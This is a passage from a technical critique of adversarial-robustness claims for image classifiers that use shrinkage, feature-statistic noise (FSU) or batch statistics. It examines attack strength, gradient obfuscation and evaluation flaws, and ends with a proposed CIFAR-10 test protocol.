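Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, address the error in the estimates instead. When estimating three or more Gaussian means together, one can lower the expected total squared error by moving all the estimates towards zero, a result known as James–Stein shrinkage. A layer with $C$ channels estimates $C$ means, so Ivolgina and colleagues replace each batch mean with

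$$\left(1 - \frac{(C-2)\,\hat\sigma^2}{\sum_c m_c^2}\right) m_c,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the means. They use a different formula for the variances, whose estimates don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

Shrinkage doesn't help remove a shared shift. If the factor in brackets is 0.9 and every image in the batch has shifted by $D$, the layer subtracts only $0.9D$.

The main theorem of Ivolgina and colleagues is that shrinkage still gives a lower expected error when an attack adds noise to the estimates. The noise must average zero, be independent of the data, and be sub-Gaussian, which means that its extreme values are no more likely than those of some Gaussian distribution. They justify this model on the grounds that attacks have a limited size. But a limited perturbation need not average zero, and an attacker who computes it from the image makes it depend on the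 data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the most damaging change.

The proof also has an error in one step, which uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction to put an upper bound on an average that is infinite for three or four channels. The theorem itself is false as stated because it sets no limit on the size of the noise, although the text leading up to it assumes that the noise is small. With 64 channels, for example, shrinkage increases the expected error if the noise acts along a single direction, its variance is more than 31 times that of the original estimates, and the true means are large in that direction.

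Ivolgina and colleagues tested a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies for batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 (just under 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The last row shows an earlier method by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu, which applies the formula for means to the variances too.

| Normalisation | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2, 81.7, 79.8 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 |
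| Shrinkage of means only | 78.7, 80.6, 79.9 | 34.4, 26.8, 16.6 | 19.6, 13.7, 5.3 |
| Shrinkage of means and variances | 80.9, 80.8, 79.1 | 42.7, 43.3, 36.4 | 27.5, 32.1, 24.5 |
| Earlier method | 76.8, 79.8, 79.1 | 37.0, 38.3, 33.5 | 28.4, 28.6, 25.5 |

Under PGD attacks, the earlier method does slightly better than the new one at two of the three batch sizes, although its formula for the variances has no theoretical basis.

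The gains are also too large for the theory to explain. The new variance formula multiplies each variance by almost exactly 1 and adds a small fraction of the geometric mean of all the channels' variances. For a batch of 128 and maps of 4 by 4 positions, that fraction is at most 0.2%, and it is smaller for larger maps. The formula therefore changes almost nothing in most channels, though it could matter in those whose variance is close to zero, where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies any perturbation. Yet adding it raised accuracy under PGD from 5.3% to 24.5% at that batch size.

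Ivolgina and colleagues also tested random noise instead of an attack. At their 3% noise level and a batch size of 64, accuracy was 30.2% with ordinary batch normalisation and 61.7% with shrinkage. They call the noise "sub-Gaussian–like", but the density they give is that of a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values leave it with no mean or variance. Unless they cut off those values, this test doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions either. The main evidence for the method is therefore its accuracy under FGSM and PGD, which are both gradient-based attacks.

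## Whether the recovered accuracy survives a stronger attack

Corrections to channel statistics alter the gradients that most attacks follow, so high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack failed to find a damaging perturbation. This doubt applies to the largest gain reported for FSU. Wang and colleagues switched on FSU's noise at test time, which raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under CW from 0.5% to 83.7%, almost as high as its clean accuracy of 84.5%.

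### How an attack can fail on a fragile network

In the earlier example, the cat class led the dog class by 0.30 on the clean photograph. Suppose someone multiplies the weights of the final classifier by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, so the network is just as fragile as before. But the lead is now 300, and the loss that FGSM and PGD normally use has a gradient proportional to about $e^{-300}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM then leaves the photograph unchanged, and the network appears perfectly robust. An attack that uses the difference between the two scores as its loss, as CW does, still works.

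In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can have this effect: its gradients may be missing or incorrect, vary at random, or vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on one of these mechanisms. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

They also list warning signs. A one-step attack should not do more damage than a multi-step one, and an attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them. Accuracy should fall as the limit on the perturbation rises, and reach zero when there is no limit, since the attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

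For random gradients, the standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $K$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of the defence's noise:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{x'} L\big(f_{r_k}(x'),\,y\big).$$

Suppose the average gradient for one colour value is 1 and each draw adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. A single draw has the right sign 69% of the time, so an FGSM step moves the value in the damaging direction by an average of only 38% of the limit. The average of 20 draws has the right sign 99% of the time, so the step moves the value by an average of 97% of the limit.

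More steps can partly replace the averaging. With one draw per step and a step size of a tenth of the limit, ten PGD steps also move the value by 38% of the limit on average. After 100 such steps, the value ends at about 92% of the limit, because correct steps gradually outnumber wrong ones and the limit keeps it from overshooting. A test with few steps and no averaging is therefore especially weak against noise.

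Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested the components of standard AutoAttack on four state-of-the-art robust models in *Less is more*. They found that EOT generally gave modest improvements and that simpler sequences of attacks often did about as well as the full set. EOT can matter far more for a network that adds its own noise at test time, so its small benefit on other models is no reason to omit it when attacking such a network.

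Averaging is not enough for every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences even though their designers had tried adaptive attacks on them. An adaptive attack has to target each defence's mechanism, and FSU's is simple enough to write down.

### CW against a network with FSU

Wang and colleagues added FSU with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ to networks that had already been adversarially trained, and used it both when the attacker computed the perturbation and when the network classified the perturbed image. The table gives some of their results, first without FSU and then with it. AT-AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images.

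| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 85.8 → 85.1 | 0.4 → 63.8 |
| AT-AWP, CIFAR-10 | 84.8 → 84.5 | 0.1 → 81.0 |
| MAIL-TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.0 → 83.0 | 0.1 → 79.8 |
| MLCAT, CIFAR-10 | 85.1 → 84.5 | 0.5 → 83.7 |
| TRADES, SVHN | 91.7 → 89.2 | 0.1 → 75.8 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 58.9 → 54.4 | 0.3 → 54.3 |
| MLCAT, CIFAR-100 | 63.5 → 58.8 | 0.1 → 59.0 |
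| TRADES, MNIST | 99.5 → 99.2 | 97.4 → 99.4 |

The paper states a limit of 8/255 for the colour datasets, but CW evidently exceeded it. MAIL-TRADES classifies 46.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at that limit and 0.1% under CW. If CW had stayed within the limit, AutoAttack would have missed successful perturbations for nearly half the images. Adversarial training makes the smallest successful perturbation larger, but an attack without a limit can still find it, so the near-zero accuracies without FSU don't show that these networks "collapse" in any unusual way.

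An accuracy of 83.7% under an unlimited attack is one of the warning signs above. It means the attack failed on most images. Wang and colleagues don't report how large the perturbations were.

Noise defeats the CW attack so easily because Wang and colleagues ran it with a confidence of 0, which leaves images just over the decision boundary. If an attacker computes such a perturbation on a network without noise, any small random change has close to an even chance of moving the image back, and rounding the colour values might do the same.

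That accounts for accuracies of up to about half the clean figure. Something else must have gone wrong for accuracy to reach 83.7%, probably that CW ran with FSU's noise switched on. The attack runs nine rounds of up to 1,000 steps, and the network draws new noise at every step. In the usual implementations, CW keeps the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong prediction at any step, even if the noise at that step was unusual.

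Suppose the cat class leads by 0.60 on a clean photograph and the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of 0.21, as in the earlier calculation. The network then misclassifies the clean photograph on about 0.23% of draws. Over 9,000 steps, it would make about 21 errors even if the attack never changed a pixel. CW records one of these errors as a success with a tiny perturbation. It then lowers the constant $c$, which weakens the push towards a wrong class in the next round. The attack can therefore return an image almost identical to the original, which the network classifies correctly on 99.8% of new draws.

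This would explain why accuracy under attack is nearly the same as clean accuracy in four of the eight rows, and how it can be higher. For MLCAT on CIFAR-100, accuracy is 0.2 points higher under attack, or 20 images out of 10,000. Two tests on the same clean images could differ by a similar amount because the noise differs. Wang and colleagues describe the higher accuracy under attack as a phenomenon worth investigating. Each of these results comes from a single trial. The results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 and SVHN fit this explanation less well, perhaps because the noise is smaller relative to those networks' leads, so an accidental error requires a larger perturbation.

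If the noise is added just before the final average, the bound from the section on FSU implies that a network that classifies 83.7% of the attacked images correctly with the noise on must classify at least 67% of them correctly with it off. In that case, the perturbations themselves were weak, and the noise at prediction repaired at most a small part of the damage.

### Attacks that only query the network

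Wang and colleagues also used two attacks that change a few pixels without computing gradients. The single-pixel attack had a maximum of 25, 50, 75 or 100 pixels. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Maximum number of pixels | TRADES | TRADES with FSU | MLCAT | MLCAT with FSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77.9% | 84.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 76.4% | 84.8% | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| 75 | 75.7% | 84.8% | 76.9% | 84.0% |
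| 100 | 75.2% | 84.9% | 76.5% | 84.0% |

Without FSU, accuracy falls as the attack is allowed to change more pixels, but with FSU it stays within about half a percentage point of clean accuracy regardless of the number. If the search stops at the first wrong prediction, as such searches usually do, an accidental error ends it early, as it does with CW.

The other attack, called the one-pixel attack although it changed up to five pixels here, did more damage. MLCAT with FSU had an accuracy of 82.3% when the attack changed one pixel and 77.9% when it changed five. Without FSU, accuracy was 80.7% and 75.2%, so FSU added less than 3 points. Neither attack computes a gradient, so these results rule out gradient noise as the only problem for an attacker. A query-based attack also has to average over the noise to determine whether a change has worked.

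### An attack designed for FSU

Wang and colleagues say that they inserted FSU "between the logits layer and the classification layer", which presumably puts it next to the final average. In a plain ResNet, the lead of the true class $y$ over another class $t$ is then

$$\hat s_y - \hat s_t = (s_y - s_t) + \alpha\sum_c (v_{y,c}-v_{t,c})\,g_c\,s_{\mu,c}.$$

The second term, the noise, depends on the image only through the spread across images $s_{\mu,c}$, and one image in a batch of 1,000 contributes very little to that spread. The gradient of the lead is therefore almost the same for every draw of the noise, so an attacker can compute it with the noise switched off instead of averaging over draws.

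The attacker does have to make the wrong class lead by more than usual. In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.21, so the cat class must trail by 0.42 for the network to be wrong on about 98% of draws. Doubling the earlier attack's shift in each of the two channel means, from 0.12 to 0.24, would be enough. CW's confidence setting allows this, because a value above zero makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount.

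FSU may well force an attacker to make larger perturbations, which would be a real benefit, but its size would need to be measured. The derivation also assumes that the classifier takes the noisy means directly as input. A PreAct ResNet applies an extra normalisation and ReLU before the average, so the noise can affect the gradient, and EOT becomes useful again.

### AutoAttack on the fine-tuned network

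Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack only for the MAIL-TRADES network and the versions of it they fine-tuned with FSU. They describe the usual four attacks in sequence and don't mention EOT, which the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences uses to average each gradient over 20 draws.

That omission matters only if the fine-tuned networks still had noise at test time. They probably didn't, because the paper presents test-time noise and fine-tuning as separate solutions, and clean accuracy doesn't fall as $\alpha$ rises (83.5% at 0.1 and 83.7% at 0.9). If the noise was off, the standard AutoAttack was the right choice, but it tested only the fine-tuned weights. The paper would then have no AutoAttack result for any network that uses FSU's noise at test time, including the one that scored 83.7% under CW.

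These are the accuracies with $\beta = 1$:

| Noise strength $\alpha$ in fine-tuning | PGD with 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 50.43% | 46.82% | 3.61 |
| 0.1 | 50.68% | 47.07% | 3.61 |
| 0.3 | 51.37% | 47.10% | 4.27 |
| 0.5 | 51.72% | 46.98% | 4.74 |
| 0.7 | 51.54% | 45.98% | 5.56 |
| 0.9 | 51.06% | 45.41% | 5.65 |

The best gain under AutoAttack is 0.28 points, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the network loses 1.41 points under AutoAttack, although it still gains 0.63 under PGD. Of the 15 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, eight did slightly better than the original network under AutoAttack and seven did worse. The difference in the last column never shrinks as the noise gets stronger, so PGD overstates robustness most for the strongly fine-tuned networks. Each result comes from a single run, but this pattern is more regular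 than the gains.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is very limited. They attribute this to one of its four attacks being targeted, meaning it tries to move the image towards each wrong class in turn. They argue that channel means and standard deviations are a low-dimensional summary that loses the direction of the features, so FSU has limitations against targeted attacks but is "universally effective" against untargeted ones.

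The first part can't be right for the last layer, where the channel means determine every class score. The second part misdescribes the difference between the attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class gets the highest score, and running a targeted attack for each wrong class is a more thorough search for the same failure. A defence that withstands only the untargeted attack is therefore not robust even against an attacker who would accept any wrong class.

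A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. FSU's fine-tuning adds noise in the direction the training attack moved the statistics, so the network may learn to resist that direction in particular. Stronger noise would then improve accuracy under similar attacks but help little against others, as in the table. Running AutoAttack's targeted and untargeted parts separately would test this, but the paper reports only the combined result.

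Targeted attacks also have an advantage against noise at test time. The usual loss weights the gradients for all the wrong classes according to their noisy scores, so the attack direction can change each time the noise is drawn. A targeted attack on the true class's lead over one wrong class avoids this because its gradient, in the formula above, barely depends on the noise.

RobustBench lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on clean images. The best fine-tuned FSU network reaches 47.1%, but comparing the two is not a fair test of the method, because the Bartoldson network is far larger than a ResNet-18 and was also trained on generated images. The 83.7% accuracy under CW can't be compared with these figures because that attack has no perturbation limit.

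### Batch statistics under the same tests

Normalising with batch statistics is one of the simplest defences that adapt at test time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated a range of more elaborate ones in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None significantly improved on the fixed networks they were built on, and some weakened those networks while using more computation.

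Batch statistics involve no random noise if the batch is fixed, and an attacker can compute gradients through them. Let $\hat z$ be a normalised value and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The gradient with respect to the value before normalisation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{v_c}}\Big(G - \overline{G} - \hat z\,\overline{G\hat z}\Big),$$

where the bars denote averages over all the values of the channel in the batch. The second term removes whatever part of the gradient the images share, and the third removes the part that would only change the scale. An attack computed this way therefore doesn't waste effort on shifts that the layer will cancel. It looks for the individual shifts that the correction leaves in place.

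With stored statistics, the gradient is just $G/\sqrt{\hat v_c}$. Perturbations computed on a network that uses stored statistics can include a large shared shift, which batch statistics then remove. These perturbations are the easiest to correct this way, and Awais and colleagues don't state whether they used them. An attacker who doesn't know the other images in the batch can substitute similar ones and average the gradient over several batches, which is expectation over transformation (EOT) with the batch as the source of randomness.

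There are also signs that their CW attack was weak. Their settings list a fixed constant $c$ of 0.01 for CIFAR-10, so they apparently didn't search for the best value. An ordinary ResNet-20 using stored statistics kept 23.7% accuracy under the attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner's original attack succeeded on every image they tried against undefended networks.

After adversarial training, switching to batch statistics raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 57.3% under CW but only 30.5% under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the relative gains were 150.0% under CW and 38.1% under PGD. One would expect this if CW left many images just over the decision boundary, where a slight change in the network can undo the attack.

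RobustNorm, the layer that Awais and colleagues designed as a replacement for batch normalisation, has a more serious problem. These are the accuracies under PGD and then CW:

| Network and dataset | Batch normalisation | RobustNorm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 20.8%, 12.7% | 72.3%, 29.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 26.3%, 12.5% | 67.5%, 32.2% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 62.8%, 42.9% | 78.2%, 61.6% |
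| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 51.5%, 30.1% | 79.3%, 50.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4.4%, 3.4% | 20.5%, 22.8% |

On the ResNet-38, RobustNorm gains 51 points of accuracy under PGD but only 16 under CW. There is no such gap on ImageNet. Vanishing gradients could cause the ResNet-38 gap. RobustNorm hardly limits the scale of the values, so the class scores may grow large, as in the example with weights multiplied by 1,000. PGD's usual loss would then have almost no gradient, while CW's loss would still have one. Nobody has checked this, and the two attacks may also differ in the size of their perturbations. A simple test would be to run PGD with CW's loss.

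### Attacks that keep the statistics fixed

Restoring a layer's channel statistics can't stop an attack that succeeds without changing them. Image P from the first example has 1s on one diagonal and 3s on the other. Swapping them leaves the mean at 2 and the standard deviation at 1. But if a filter in the next layer subtracts the sum of the first diagonal from the sum of the second, the swap changes its output from 4 to −4. Neither FSU nor normalising by stored, batch or single-image statistics can reverse the swap.

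For a general change $\Delta$ to a feature map $z$, the mean and variance stay the same if

$$\overline{\Delta} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\mathrm{cov}(z,\Delta) + \mathrm{var}(\Delta) = 0.$$

Preserving a channel's mean and standard deviation imposes two conditions on the attacker. The first block of a ResNet-18 has 64 channels, so preserving all of its output statistics means meeting 128 conditions, with 3,072 colour values to adjust. If the conditions were unrelated to the direction of the attack, meeting them would weaken the attack by only about 2% at the same $L_2$ length. In a real network they may be related, and the loss would then be larger.

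The attacker can't do this everywhere. The convolutions of a ResNet-18 have about 3,900 output channels, each with a mean and a standard deviation, which makes about 7,800 conditions, more than there are colour values. It is impossible in the last layer, because the prediction depends only on the channel means. An attack could still keep the batch's distribution unchanged there by exchanging the means of cat and dog images, as in the earlier table.

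In practice an attacker would add a penalty to the loss for one or more layers:

$$L(x',y) - \lambda\sum_c\left[\frac{(\mu'_c-\mu_c)^2}{s_{\mu,c}^2} + \frac{(\sigma'_c-\sigma_c)^2}{s_{\sigma,c}^2}\right].$$

Raising $\lambda$ constrains the channel means and standard deviations more tightly. If accuracy under attack then rises a lot, the shift in that layer helps cause the errors, but if accuracy barely rises, the shift is a side effect of the attack.

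*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, by Xu, Tao and Zhang, describes the closest published attack, which limits how far each value in a chosen layer may move. The limit is measured in percentiles of that value's distribution over the training images. If the limit is 10 percentile points and the distribution is Gaussian, a value at the median may move by 0.25 standard deviations, while one at the 85th percentile may rise by 0.61. Xu and colleagues apply the limit before a ReLU because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero, which would hide changes among them. A penalty in the loss keeps the values close to their limits while the attack changes the pixels.

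They tested five ImageNet networks, including adversarially trained ones, and report a 95% attack success rate with images that people couldn't easily tell from the originals in a short time. They found that existing adversarial training had little effect, and point out that limits on the mean and standard deviation of activations can't describe these perturbations.

However, this doesn't show that an attack can hold channel statistics fixed. If every value in a map moved by 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction, the channel mean would move by the same amount, which could be large compared with how much that mean varies across images. The pixel changes are also much larger than in the tests above. In the paper's example image, the largest change is 58/255, about seven times the usual limit. Since the attack still causes errors while limiting changes in a deep layer, a natural next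 experiment would be to add the penalty above and limit pixel changes to 8/255.

### A test protocol

The following steps would test either correction on CIFAR-10, including the larger gains that Wang and colleagues claim in their June 2025 revision.

1. Set an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and give the attacker the weights, the correction and the distribution of any noise. Use batches of 1, 8 and 128 images. For the two larger sizes, attack all the images, half of them and only one, and record clean accuracy for each batch size.
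2. Attack the network with the correction switched off, and again with it switched on. For batch statistics, compute the gradients through the batch mean and variance. For FSU, average each gradient over at least 20 draws.
3. Use PGD with its usual loss, with the difference between two class scores, and with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. Increase the number of steps from 20 to 100 to 500, and the number of draws from 20 to 100, until accuracy stops falling.
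4. Run AutoAttack, in its version for randomised defences if the network adds noise. Add Square Attack with scores averaged over several draws, so that one accidental error can't end the search.
5. Save every perturbed image and classify it with the correction off and on. With noise, use 100 new draws and record the share that are correct. An image that the network gets wrong on 5% of draws would fail at least one of four single checks 19% of the time, so counting any error as a success would understate robustness.
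6. For each image, keep the lowest accuracy over all the attacks, and average these figures over the test set.
7. Run CW with several confidence values. Report the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong on more than half of new draws, with and without the correction.
8. Raise the limit until accuracy approaches zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is failing and the earlier figures are unreliable.
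9. Repeat the strongest attack with the penalty on channel statistics, one layer at a time, and plot accuracy against the remaining shift.
10. Compare the result with the same network without the correction under its own strongest attack. For FSU, add a network with ordinary Gaussian noise that lowers clean accuracy equally, and for fine-tuning, one with the same number of extra passes of adversarial training. Train at least five copies of each, and count a gain only if it exceeds the variation between copies.
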